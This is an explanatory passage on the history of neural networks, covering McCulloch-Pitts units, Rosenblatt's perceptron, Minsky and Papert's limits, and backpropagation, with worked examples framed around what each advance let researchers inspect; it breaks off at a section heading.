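# Neural networks from the perceptron to the transformer, and what each advance let researchers see inside them

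## What there is to inspect in a neural network

An artificial neural network is a computing system made of many simple elements, called units or neurons, that pass numbers to one another along connections of different strengths. These networks now translate text, recognise faces and hold conversations. Engineers choose how the units connect and how the connection strengths should change in response to examples, but nobody writes the rules the network follows. The resulting strengths determine what it does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the effort to understand what such a system has learned, and why it behaves as it does, interpretability. Researchers doing this work start with a very large collection of numbers.

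### The unit

McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, described an idealised nerve cell that either fires or stays silent. It fires if the number of its excitatory connections that have just been active reaches a fixed threshold, but a single active inhibitory connection stops it. The wiring does not change. They built small nets of these cells for "A or B", "A and B" and "A and not B", then showed how to combine these into larger nets.

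McCulloch and Pitts designed one of their example nets to explain an illusion. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment feels hot, while longer contact produces only a feeling of cold. They wrote this as two rules. The "heat" cell should fire if the heat receptor fires, or if the cold receptor fires and then stops. The "cold" cell should fire if the cold receptor fires at two successive moments. They then drew a net that obeys both rules. The meaning of every cell in it is obvious because they put each one there for a purpose.

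Later networks replaced the count and the veto with a weighted sum. A unit multiplies each input $x_i$ by a number $w_i$, its weight, adds up the products, adds a further constant $b$, the bias, and passes the total through a fixed nonlinear function $f$:

$$y = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

*Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) treats the bias as one more weight, on an extra input that always equals 1. The bias is equivalent to the old threshold with the sign reversed. The paper's function $f$ is a smooth S-shaped curve, $f(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, which turns any total into a number between 0 and 1. If $f$ were linear, any stack of units would reduce to a single weighted sum.

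The cells of 1943 fit the same formula. Let $f$ be a step function that gives 1 for totals above zero and 0 otherwise, and suppose the unit has two inputs, each 0 or 1. Weights of 1 and 1 with a bias of −0.5 make an "or" unit. Changing the bias to −1.5 makes it an "and" unit. Weights of 1 and −1 with a bias of −0.5 give "the first and not the second".

A unit with the S-shaped curve might have three inputs, weights of 2, −1 and 0.5, and a bias of −1. If the inputs are 1, 0 and 1, the total is 2 + 0 + 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the output is about 0.82. If the inputs are 0, 1 and 1, the total is 0 − 1 + 0.5 − 1 = −1.5, and the output is about 0.18.

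### Weights, activations and layers

Both calculations used the same weights and bias. Training sets these numbers, and afterwards they stay fixed for every input. The outputs, 0.82 and 0.18, are activations, which the unit computes anew for each input. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah compares a network's weights to a compiled computer program, which contains machine instructions without the programmer's readable text. In this comparison, activations correspond to the values in memory while the program runs.

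Most networks arrange their units in layers. The input layer holds the data, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Each later layer computes its activations from those of the layer before it, and the last one, the output layer, holds the answer. The layers in between are called hidden layers. Rumelhart and colleagues define hidden units as those whose states the task does not specify. A designer knows what each pixel and each possible answer means, but does not choose what, for example, unit 37 of the third layer represents. The training procedure determines when that unit is active, and therefore what it represents.

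### Training, and what the teacher does not know

Training starts from small random weights and a set of examples with known answers. Rumelhart and colleagues measure the error by taking the difference between each output $y$ and the desired output $d$, squaring it, and adding up over all output units and all examples:

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum (y - d)^2$$

Suppose the unit above should have given 1 for its first set of inputs. Its output of 0.82 makes the error about 0.0166. Raising the first weight from 2 to 2.1 raises the output to 0.83 and cuts the error to about 0.0141. Raising the second weight would change nothing here, because the second input was 0. The gradient lists how sensitive the error is to each weight. Training repeatedly moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) compare the weights to knobs, and a typical system of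 their day had hundreds of millions of them. Finding the gradient for the weights of hidden units takes a special procedure called backpropagation.

Training a neural network doesn't require anyone to know what each parameter is for. Alan Turing anticipated this before there were any notable trained networks. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it, and remarked that its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the aim is to have a clear mental picture of the machine's state at each moment. *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Bau, 2024) gives this ignorance as one reason computer scientists were slow to take up machine learning in its early decades.

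Researchers can inspect every number in an artificial neural network, but the difficulty is working out what the numbers mean. Barez and colleagues point out that a researcher can observe and alter the network's internal states directly, which is rarely possible with a brain.

### Local and distributed codes

A representation is the pattern of activations by which a network encodes something about its input. In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) distinguish local from distributed representations. A local representation uses one unit for each thing, while a distributed representation represents each thing as a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in representing many things.

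Coloured shapes illustrate the difference. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) takes this example from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. The version here has only four concepts, with 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one.

| Concept | Local code, four units | Distributed code, one unit for "red" and one for "circle" | Distributed code, two units with an arbitrary assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
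| Red circle | 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 | 1 1 |
| Red square | 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 | 0 1 |
| Blue circle | 0 0 1 0 | 0 1 | 0 0 |
| Blue square | 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 | 1 0 |

Anyone who watches the local code for a while can label its units. The code with a "red" unit and a "circle" unit is almost as easy to label, even though no single unit stands for a red circle. The arbitrary code is much harder. Its first unit is active for red circles and blue squares, which share neither colour nor shape. Its second unit happens to mark red, but no unit marks shape, and no weighted sum of the two activations with a cut-off will separate the circles from the squares. All three codes distinguish the four concepts perfectly, so a test of the network's answers might never reveal which one it uses.

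Distributed codes need fewer units than local codes. To represent every combination of four colours and four shapes, a local code needs sixteen units, a code with one unit per colour and one per shape needs eight, and an arbitrary code can use just four. Distributed codes also let a network generalise what it learns to similar things. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. If its patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas overlap, the same weight changes make it more likely to infer that gorillas like onions too. In a local code, changing the chimpanzee unit's connections does not affect the gorilla unit.

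In a distributed code with separate units for red, blue, circle and square, a red circle beside a blue square activates exactly the same units as a blue circle beside a red square. Hinton and colleagues call this the binding problem. A local code avoids it by using a separate unit for every combination.

They also worked out how precisely a group of units can represent a feature when each unit responds to a wide range of values. If a dot moves in a straight line across a plane, and each unit is active whenever the dot is inside that unit's circular zone, the pattern of active units changes each time the dot crosses the edge of a zone. Larger zones overlap more, so the dot crosses more edges and the pattern gives its position more precisely. For $n$ units with zones of radius $r$, and a feature with $k$ adjustable properties, accuracy is proportional to $nr^{k-1}$. An edge in three-dimensional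 space has six such properties, so doubling the radius makes the code 32 times as accurate. The gain disappears when many features are close together, because each zone then contains several at once. But when features are sparse, large zones are more efficient, and a researcher who inspects one unit at a time learns very little about a feature compared with what the combination of active units would reveal.

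Hinton and colleagues also warned people who build networks by hand. Putting in all the connections yourself makes it easier to believe that you understand the network, but they wrote that this understanding can often be illusory if the whole pattern of influences among the units is what really produces the network's behavior.

### Three ways of looking inside

The easiest way to study any machine is to give it inputs and watch what comes out, but this can fail even for a small program. Turing described one on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered one sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the next one. McCulloch and Pitts had proved that indefinitely many different wirings of their nets produce the same behaviour, so no one can infer the wiring from behaviour alone. Barez and colleagues note that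 two models can give identical answers in every test while one relies on a sound method and the other on a shortcut that will fail elsewhere. Researchers can also look inside a network, which they do in three ways.

**Reading the weights.** A researcher can work out from a unit's weights how it would respond to any input values. The weights don't show which values occur in practice, or what those values mean when they come from other hidden units. For example, the two weights and bias of the "and" unit described earlier prove that it computes "and". If its inputs are "red" and "circle", it detects red circles. But if its inputs are units 12 and 85 of the layer below, the researcher first has to find out what those units detect.

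**Recording activations.** A record of activations shows how units respond to the inputs presented and what information is available in them, but not whether the rest of the network uses that information. The usual tool for large networks is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from the activations. Olah points out that a probe for "red" succeeds on the local code by adding the activations of the red-circle unit and the red-square unit. Yet the code contains no unit for red, and the network may never treat red things alike.

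**Changing something and watching the output.** An intervention can show that a part affects the output in the cases tested, but not how it does so or whether other parts do the same thing. The simplest intervention is ablation, which sets a unit's activation to zero or removes the unit. Suppose two hidden units both detect red, and an "or" unit reads from both. Ablating either one changes nothing, so a researcher who tried them one at a time would conclude that neither matters. Barez and colleagues count incompleteness among the main limits of such work on large models. An experiment can establish one causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour.

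The three methods work best together. A probe may suggest that a combination of activations encodes a property, and a researcher can then alter that combination to see whether the output changes as expected. How much each method reveals depends heavily on the network's design, which has changed many times since 1943.

| Year | Development | What it made readable |
|---|---|---|
| 1943 | McCulloch–Pitts unit | The logic of nets that people wired by hand |
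| 1958 | Perceptron: learned weights on top of fixed units | How much each fixed detector counts towards the answer |
| 1986 | Backpropagation popularised: training for hidden units | Features that no designer had specified, in the weights of small networks |
| 1987 | Recording and damaging hidden layers | How trained networks group their inputs, and how they fail when damaged |
| 1990 | Simple recurrent network: a state carried from word to word | The path of that state through a sentence |
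| 2012–2014 | Deep convolutional networks for images, and ways to visualise them | Pictures of what filters and single units respond to |
| 2013 | Word vectors learned from large collections of text | Properties such as gender and plural as directions |
| 2014 | Attention: adjustable links between words | Which words the network draws on at each step |
| 2015 | Skip connections: each block of layers adds to its input | A running sum to inspect at every depth |
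| 2017 | Transformer: attention combined with skip connections | Separate contributions of each part to that sum |
| 2022–2023 | Superposition hypothesis and sparse autoencoders for language models | Features spread over many units |
| 2022–2026 | Written reasoning, and tools that turn activations into text | Some intermediate steps in ordinary language |

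## The perceptron: learned weights on top of fixed units (1958 to 1969)

McCulloch and Pitts could explain every cell in their nets because they had chosen every connection. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, wanted a network, which he called the perceptron, that began with largely random wiring and learned from experience, as he thought brains did.

### Rosenblatt's machine

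Rosenblatt (1958), in *The Perceptron*, described a machine with three stages. The first is a grid of sensory points that acts as a retina, and each point is on if light falls on it. The second is a set of association units. Each takes input from a random scatter of sensory points, some excitatory and some inhibitory, and fires if the excitation minus the inhibition reaches a threshold. The third is a set of response units, one for each possible answer. Each response unit receives signals from its own large set of association units and suppresses those outside that set, so that one answer wins. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, reports that the Mark I, the machine Rosenblatt's group built, had 400 sensory points, 512 association units and 8 response units, with at most 40 sensory points feeding any one association unit.

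Training changes only the last stage. In the 1958 paper, each association unit has one adjustable number, its "value", which sets the strength of its output. The experimenter shows a pattern and forces the desired response, and the association units active then gain value. Rosenblatt compared three versions of this rule. In the alpha system, an active unit gains a fixed amount and keeps it. In the beta system, each response's set of units gains value at a constant total rate, divided among the active units. In the gamma system, the active units gain as much in total as the inactive units in their set lose. Gamma did best in his calculations when some responses received more examples than others, because a frequently trained response could not build up a larger total.

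None of these three rules depends on whether the machine's own answer was right. Rosenblatt also considered "bivalent" systems, in which active units can lose value after a wrong answer. These are closer to the rule textbooks now teach.

Random wiring can support learning because similar patterns overlap. Two squares in roughly the same place cover many of the same sensory points, so they activate many of the same association units, and any value those units gained from the first square also counts for the second. Rosenblatt worked out that this is enough if an association unit that responds to one pattern is more likely than average to respond to another pattern of the same class and less likely than average to respond to one of a different class. Accuracy on new patterns then approaches accuracy on the training patterns. When he instead assumed patterns of random dots with arbitrary labels,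 the machine could memorise some of them but did no better than chance on new ones.

The dependence on overlap was also a weakness. Olazaran notes that Rosenblatt openly admitted that a simple perceptron would not treat a square on the left of the retina as similar to one on the right. Rosenblatt also wrote in the 1958 paper that the machine could learn to name a colour or a shape, but that "name the object left of the square" was generally too difficult because it depends on a relation between two things.

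### A memory with no code to read

Rosenblatt opened his paper by asking where memories are. On one view, which he called "coded memory", the brain stores images of what it has sensed. Anyone who understood the code or the wiring diagram could then reconstruct those images from their traces, much as one develops a photographic negative. Rosenblatt took the opposite, "connectionist" position, that the images may never be recorded at all and that learning leaves a set of connections that favour certain responses. He wrote that "there is never any simple mapping of the stimulus into memory" that would let someone reconstruct it later.

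This is an early statement of the problem of inspecting a trained network. Rosenblatt's claim was about brains, with the perceptron as an illustration, but it applies to the perceptron too. An engineer could measure every value in the machine and still have no way to read back what it had been shown. Rosenblatt also expected the memory to be distributed, so that removing some of the association units would slightly weaken every association.

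### The error-correction rule

The textbook rule came a few years later and changes the weights only after a mistake. For a step-function unit with output $y$ and right answer $d$, the rule is

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + (d-y)\,x_i, \qquad b \leftarrow b + (d-y)$$

If the unit should have fired and didn't, the weights of all its active inputs go up. If it fired wrongly, they go down.

In this example, a unit uses the rule to learn "or" from two inputs. All the numbers start at zero, and training cycles through the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11. The table lists only the steps at which the unit makes a mistake.

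| Mistake | Inputs | Output | Right answer | Weights afterwards | Bias afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 1 | 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 0 | 1 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 0 | 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |

After the fourth mistake, the unit gets everything right. It fires if $x_1 + x_2 > 0$, and the two equal weights show that either input is enough on its own. If training had started with 11 and then 00, the unit would have reached the same weights after two mistakes. This illustrates Rosenblatt's point on a small scale, since a reader can work out from the final weights what the unit computes but not which examples it learned from.

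The perceptron convergence theorem guarantees that this procedure ends if some set of weights gets every example right. To see why, let $x$ be an example written as a list of numbers, including a constant 1 for the bias. Let $t$ be +1 if the right answer is 1, and −1 if it is 0. Let $u$ be a list of weights that gets every example right, scaled to length 1, so $u \cdot x$ is the weighted sum. The margin $\gamma$ is the smallest value of $t(u \cdot x)$ over all the examples. It measures how much room there is in the hardest case, and it must be above zero. Let $R$ be the length of the longest example.

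Each mistake adds $tx$ to the current weights $w$, which raises $u \cdot w$ by at least $\gamma$. After $k$ mistakes, $u \cdot w$ is therefore at least $k\gamma$. The length of $w$ grows more slowly. A mistake happens only when $t(w \cdot x)$ is zero or negative, so each one adds at most $R^2$ to the squared length of $w$, and after $k$ mistakes the length is at most $\sqrt{k}\,R$. Because $u$ has length 1, $u \cdot w$ can't be greater than the length of $w$. So $k\gamma \le \sqrt{k}\,R$, which gives

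$$k \le \frac{R^2}{\gamma^2}$$

The limit doesn't depend on the number of examples or their order. For "or", the longest example is (1, 1, 1), so $R^2 = 3$. Weights of 2 and 2 with a bias of −1, scaled to length 1, give a margin of 1/3. The rule can therefore make at most 27 mistakes, and in the run above it made four.

### Why no weights compute "exclusive or"

The theorem promises nothing when no successful weights exist. The standard example is "exclusive or", or XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A unit that computes it would have to satisfy four inequalities:

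$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{inputs } 0\,0:&\quad b \le 0\\
\text{inputs } 1\,0:&\quad w_1 + b > 0\\
\text{inputs } 0\,1:&\quad w_2 + b > 0\\
\text{inputs } 1\,1:&\quad w_1 + w_2 + b \le 0
\end{aligned}
$$

Adding the second and third inequalities gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b > 0$. Adding the first and fourth gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b \le 0$. These contradict each other, so no weights satisfy all four, and the error-correction rule would keep changing its weights forever.

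The four possible input pairs form the corners of a square when plotted. A single unit outputs 1 on one side of a straight line and 0 on the other. A line can cut off the corner 00, which gives "or", but no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other, as XOR requires. Functions whose 1s and 0s can be divided by a line (or, with more inputs, a flat surface) are called linearly separable. Researchers knew about this limit early. Olazaran quotes a 1961 review in which J. K. Hawkins used XOR as the example and added that the share of functions a single layer can compute shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows.

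A full perceptron can compute XOR because it has association units between the inputs and the output. If one of these units fires only when both inputs are on, then $x_1 + x_2 - 2 \times (\text{both}) > 0$ computes XOR. The common claim that perceptrons can't compute XOR is true only if no association unit combines the two inputs.

### The order of a question

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, mathematicians at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked how many inputs the association units have to combine. *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (Minsky and Papert, 1967) contains many of the proofs that appeared two years later in their book *Perceptrons*. They studied predicates, or yes-or-no questions about the figure on the retina. The order of a predicate is the smallest number $k$ for which a weighted sum of fixed units, each depending on at most $k$ points, can give the correct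 answer. The definition allows any number of units and any weights.

| Question about the figure | Order |
|---|---|
| Does it cover more than $M$ points? | 1 |
| Does it cover exactly $M$ points? | 2 |
| Is it a single solid convex shape? | at most 3 |
| Is it the outline of a complete circle? | at most 4 |
| Does it cover an odd number of points? | the number of points on the retina |
| Is it all in one piece? | grows without limit as the retina grows |

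Convexity has a low order because a figure is convex unless two of its points have a midpoint outside it. One unit for each pair of points can check three points, the pair and its midpoint, and the perceptron classifies the figure as convex if none of these units fires. But low-order questions don't always combine into low-order ones. Suppose the retina is divided into three regions, A, B and C. The question "Are there more points in A than in C?" has order 1, and so does "Are there more points in B than in C?" Minsky and Papert proved that asking whether both are true has no fixed order.

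Every predicate has some order, because units that depend on the whole retina can express any predicate. A perceptron that computes a high-order predicate loses the advantage of combining many small, simple observations.

### Parity and the group invariance theorem

Parity is the question of whether the number of active points is odd, and XOR is parity for two points. Minsky and Papert used a result they called the group invariance theorem to find the order of parity. Suppose that certain rearrangements of the points never change the right answer and only swap the fixed units among themselves. Then if any set of weights works, there is also a working set that gives equal weights to any two units that a rearrangement can turn into each other.

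The proof works by averaging weights. If a predicate of two inputs stays the same when the inputs are swapped, and weights of 3 and 5 compute it, then weights of 5 and 3 also compute it. So do their averages, 4 and 4, because the average of two positive totals is positive, and the average of two totals at or below zero is also at or below zero. A mathematician can therefore rule out all possible weights by checking only the symmetrical ones.

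Parity doesn't depend on where the points are, so every rearrangement leaves it unchanged. Minsky and Papert showed that one can replace any fixed unit with a weighted sum of "masks", units that fire when all of their own points are on, without using more points per unit. By the theorem, all masks with $j$ points can share one weight $\alpha_j$. If $n$ points on the retina are on, the number of active masks of size $j$ is $\binom{n}{j}$, so the total reaching the response unit is

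$$P(n) = \alpha_0 + \alpha_1 n + \alpha_2 \frac{n(n-1)}{2} + \dots + \alpha_K \binom{n}{K}$$

This is a polynomial of degree at most $K$, the size of the largest mask. It must be above zero when $n$ is odd and at or below zero when $n$ is even. On a retina of $N$ points, it therefore has to switch between the two $N$ times as $n$ goes from 0 to $N$, and a polynomial of degree $K$ can do this at most $K$ times. So $K$ must be at least $N$, and some unit needs a connection from every point. On the Mark I, that would have meant 400 connections to one unit instead of 40.

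The weights would also be enormous. If the totals for odd and even counts are to differ by at least 2, the average weight on masks of size $j$ must exceed $2^j$ in magnitude, which is over a million for masks of 20 points. Minsky and Papert calculated that storing all the weights would take twice as much memory as listing every pattern with an even count, and the list would be easier for a researcher to understand.

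### Connectedness

The book's simplest proof about connectedness, which Olazaran reproduces, assumes that each fixed unit covers only a small area. Three long parallel lines illustrate the proof. At each end, a short bar joins the middle line to either the top or the bottom line. If both bars join it to the same line, the remaining line is disconnected. If one bar goes up and the other goes down, all three lines are connected.

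No unit reaches both ends, so flipping the left bar changes the total by the same amount whichever way the right bar points. As in the XOR argument, the totals for the two connected figures therefore have the same sum as the totals for the two disconnected ones. Correct classification is then impossible, because it requires both connected totals to be above zero and both disconnected totals to be at or below zero.

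Limiting the number of points each unit sees, instead of the area, still doesn't let a perceptron tell whether a figure of any size is in one piece. Minsky and Papert took a block of $2m+1$ rows, each $4m^2$ squares long, and filled in every other row, starting with the first. The figure is in one piece only if each of the $m$ rows in between has at least one filled square. They proved that checking this takes units that see at least $m$ points, so the number needed grows with the retina. A conventional program can avoid this limit by marking one square of the figure, spreading the mark from neighbour to neighbour, and then checking whether any square of the figure remains unmarked.

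Minsky and Papert reached these results without recording activations or training a machine. An online comment posted under Minsky's name stresses that the theorems are about whether any suitable weights exist, so a better training method can't refute them. Barez and colleagues count the work as an early attempt to classify what neural networks can and cannot compute. The theorems cover every perceptron of a given design, which no inspection of individual machines could do, but they don't show what a particular trained perceptron has learned.

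### Did the book end the research?

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert dealt almost entirely with machines that have one layer of adjustable weights. They gave an "intuitive judgement that the extension" to more layers "is sterile", but called it an important problem to confirm or reject this. Neural network research then went through a long decline. The Open University says the book "is often credited with bringing an end to the generous funding" for perceptrons.

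Some of the evidence for this comes from Minsky and Papert themselves. Minsky told an interviewer in 1981 that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons, "but our book put a stop to those". Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, admitted to "some hostility" behind the research and to a belief that perceptrons were wasting money and effort. But he denied that they had set out to prove neural networks useless. He wrote that more than half of the book was about surprising things perceptrons can do, and that other researchers in artificial intelligence had appropriated it as proof that all neural networks were bad.

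The dates are evidence against the familiar story. Olazaran, a sociologist who interviewed many of the people involved, found that two of the main American groups had given up before the book appeared. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University repeatedly tried and failed to train networks with several layers. By about 1965 it was moving to adaptive filters for antennas and telephone lines. A group at the Stanford Research Institute ran short of money at about the same time and turned to a robot that it programmed with explicit symbols and rules. An official at the Office of Naval Research, Rosenblatt's main sponsor, recalled that well before 1969 Rosenblatt had already failed to attract larger sums. Rosenblatt kept working on perceptrons until he died in a boating accident in 1971.

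His colleague David Block replied to the book in 1970, writing that perceptron researchers had regarded the single-layer machine as "a temporary handhold", but Minsky and Papert had treated it as the final structure. He also pointed out that people can't see at a glance whether a large set contains an odd or even number of dots.

*A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (Olazaran, 1996) argues that the book came to be read as a verdict on all neural networks because the rival symbolic approach was by then gaining funding and authority. This seems more plausible than the familiar story, though it doesn't absolve Minsky, who had been making many of the same arguments in public since the late 1950s. The book can't have driven out groups that had already left, but it may well have discouraged others from replacing them. The evidence for that is mostly what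 participants remembered years later.

### One readable layer

Researchers could read one layer of learned weights in a 1960s perceptron, which showed how much each association unit counted for or against each response. They could also trace an association unit's wires back to the retina to see what it responded to, but they would find the same random scatter of points after training as before. Training could not make a unit detect corners or curves because it never changed the connections leading into that unit.

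Olazaran reports that Rosenblatt's 1962 list of open problems included finding an efficient way to train the connections before the last layer. The error-correction rule requires the correct output for each unit it adjusts. The experimenter can supply this for a response unit, but nobody knew how to work it out for an association unit in the middle of the network. This remained the obstacle until backpropagation made it possible to train hidden units.

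## Backpropagation: hidden units that learn what to represent (1985 to 1986)

When a network with hidden units gives a wrong answer, any of its weights could have caused the error. Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski (1985), in *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines*, called this the credit-assignment problem and blamed it for the demise of perceptrons. Their network could train its hidden units without anyone deciding what those units should do, but it learned very slowly.

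### The Boltzmann machine

The units of a Boltzmann machine are either on or off, and each connection has the same weight in both directions. If $s_i$ is 1 when unit $i$ is on and 0 when it is off, the state of the whole network has an "energy"

$$U = -\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,s_i s_j$$

which is low when units joined by positive weights are on together. Biases again count as extra weights. Units switch at random, but not with equal odds. When unit $k$ gets a chance to switch, it adds up the weights from its active neighbours and turns on with probability

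$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(\sum_i w_{ki}s_i\right)/T}}$$

The "temperature" $T$ sets the amount of randomness. Starting hot and cooling gradually helps the network avoid getting stuck in a poor state. If the network then runs long enough at a fixed temperature, it reaches equilibrium, where the probability of any state depends only on that state's energy.

Training compares two conditions. In the first, the experimenter fixes the visible units to show an example, lets the hidden units settle, and measures how often units $i$ and $j$ are on together. Call this $p_{ij}$. In the second, nothing is fixed, and the same measurement gives $p'_{ij}$. Each weight then changes by

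$$\Delta w_{ij} = \varepsilon\,(p_{ij} - p'_{ij})$$

where $\varepsilon$ sets the size of the step. This strengthens a connection if its two units coincide more often with the examples present than without them. Everything the rule needs is available at the two ends of the connection, so no error signal has to travel through the network, as *Boltzmann Machines* points out in a comparison with backpropagation.

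Ackley and colleagues tested the method on the encoder problem. The machine has two groups of four visible units, connected only through two hidden units. One unit is active in each group, and its position is the same in both. The hidden units therefore need a different on-off pattern for each of the four positions. The machine found such a code in all 250 runs, after a median of 110 learning cycles.

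Learning is slow because the network has to reach equilibrium before each measurement. One learning cycle needed 16 coolings, each followed by a period of counting, and took 320 time steps in total. In each step, every unit got on average one chance to switch. A typical run took about 35,000 steps to produce a code with four entries. With eight positions and three hidden units, 16 of 20 runs found a complete code within 4,000 cycles, and the median was 1,570.

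Ackley and colleagues drew each unit as a box containing a small map of the network, with white rectangles for positive weights, black ones for negative weights, and larger rectangles for stronger weights. These drawings made it easy to see which hidden pattern the trained network used for each position. The hidden units had no meaning beyond that, because the four positions shared no properties that a unit could represent.

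### An algorithm with many discoverers

Backpropagation replaces this waiting with a single backward pass of arithmetic. Several people found it before 1986. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) traces its core idea to control theory around 1960. Seppo Linnainmaa described it for computations in general in a 1970 master's thesis that did not mention neural networks. Paul Werbos gave a formal version in 1974 and, according to *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), described the first efficient application to neural networks in 1981. David Rumelhart reinvented the method in 1982, according to *backstory of backpropagation*. David Parker and Yann LeCun also developed their own versions, which Rumelhart and his colleagues acknowledged in their 1986 paper.

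Even the name predates 1985. Rosenblatt wrote of a "back-propagating error-correction procedure" in 1962, but he meant rules of thumb for inventing error signals for the hidden units. *backstory of backpropagation* offers several guesses about why he and his contemporaries missed the modern method. The first is bad luck, and the second is the belief that real neurons either fire or don't, which led researchers to keep using step functions. A step function is flat on both sides of its jump, so a small change in a weight usually has no effect on the output, and there is no gradient to follow.

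The 1986 paper made backpropagation popular. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* also credits the paper with showing experimentally that useful representations emerge in hidden layers.

### Passing the error backwards

The calculation starts with an ordinary forward pass. With $w_{ji}$ for the weight from unit $i$ to unit $j$, and $f$ for the S-shaped function, this is

$$s_j = \sum_i w_{ji}\,y_i, \qquad y_j = f(s_j)$$

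The error for one example is again $E = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j (y_j - d_j)^2$. The backward pass uses the chain rule of calculus to work out how sensitive $E$ is to everything that came before:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{output activation:}&\quad \frac{\partial E}{\partial y_j} = y_j - d_j\\
\text{total input:}&\quad \frac{\partial E}{\partial s_j} = \frac{\partial E}{\partial y_j}\; y_j(1-y_j)\\
\text{weight:}&\quad \frac{\partial E}{\partial w_{ji}} = \frac{\partial E}{\partial s_j}\; y_i\\
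\text{activation one layer down:}&\quad \frac{\partial E}{\partial y_i} = \sum_j \frac{\partial E}{\partial s_j}\; w_{ji}
\end{aligned}
$$

The factor $y_j(1-y_j)$ is the slope of the S-shaped curve. The last line supplies the step Rosenblatt lacked, calculating each hidden unit's contribution to the error by adding up its effects through all the units it feeds. The result replaces $y_j - d_j$ for that hidden unit, and the same steps then work for each layer below, down to the inputs.

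Suppose a hidden unit with an activation of 0.5 feeds two output units through weights of 2 and −1. The first output is 0.8 and should be 1. The second is 0.4 and should be 0. The sensitivities of the error to their total inputs are

$$(0.8-1)\times 0.8\times 0.2 = -0.032 \qquad\text{and}\qquad (0.4-0)\times 0.4\times 0.6 = 0.096$$

For the hidden unit's activation, this gives $-0.032\times 2 + 0.096\times(-1) = -0.16$. The minus sign means a higher activation would reduce the error, by pushing the first output up and the second down. Multiplying by the hidden unit's slope, $0.5\times 0.5$, gives $-0.04$, so if one of the unit's inputs is 1, the weight on that input should go up. The calculation shows which way to move the hidden unit's activation, so nobody has to specify a target for it.

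Rumelhart and colleagues added up these sensitivities over all the examples, a pass they called a sweep, and then changed each weight by

$$\Delta w(t) = -\varepsilon\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial w(t)} + \alpha\,\Delta w(t-1)$$

The second term, momentum, carries over part of the previous change. If the gradient stays the same from one sweep to the next and $\alpha$ is 0.9, the steps grow to ten times their original size. If the gradient keeps changing sign, successive steps partly cancel. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) compares this to a ball bearing rolling down a surface inside a thick liquid.

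The backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward pass. The obvious alternative, nudging one weight at a time and measuring the error again, needs a new forward pass for every weight. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* reports a test on a physics formula with 50 variables. Nudging took 29 times as long as evaluating the formula once, and the backward method took about twice as long. For a network with a million weights, nudging would need a million forward passes to compute a single update, which would make training impractical.

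The initial weights have to be random. If two hidden units start with the same connections and the same weights, they receive the same error signals and stay identical throughout training. Small random differences let them develop separate roles, but which unit gets which role then depends on chance. A label such as "unit 2 encodes age" may therefore be right for one trained network and wrong for another, even if both learned from the same examples.

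### Circuits nobody designed

*Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, a longer account of the same work by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, includes several small networks whose weights they could read completely. One of them learned XOR in 558 sweeps. Its output unit had a positive bias, so it was on by default. The hidden unit turned the output off when neither input was on, whereas the obvious solution uses a hidden unit that fires when both are on. The inputs also had negative weights directly to the output, which were enough to turn it off only when both inputs were on. The output therefore stayed on when exactly one input was on, as XOR requires.

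They ran the XOR problem hundreds of times, and training got stuck only twice, with the output at 0.5 for two of the four inputs. The risk of getting stuck had been a standard objection to following a gradient, but in their experience it rarely happened unless a network had barely enough connections for its task.

Parity was the hardest problem for perceptrons. A network with four inputs and four hidden units learned it after 2,825 sweeps. Rumelhart and colleagues drew a tidied version of the solution, in which the first hidden unit fires if at least one input is on, the second if at least two are, and so on. Their weights to the output are +1, −1, +1 and −1, so the output unit receives 1 when an odd number of inputs is on and 0 when an even number is. With three inputs on, for example, it receives 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and with two it receives 1 − 1 = 0. The trained network counted the inputs that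 were off instead, which works equally well for four inputs. Each hidden unit receives every input, so the result doesn't contradict Minsky and Papert's theorem. The network avoids the enormous weights they described because its hidden units respond to the number of active inputs instead of detecting particular combinations.

The encoder problem with eight positions gave a less readable result. In one solution, the three hidden units took the values (0.5, 0, 0) for the first position, (0, 1, 0) for the second and (1, 1, 0) for the third. Each position had a different code, as the task required, but no unit stood for anything a person could name.

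### The symmetry detector

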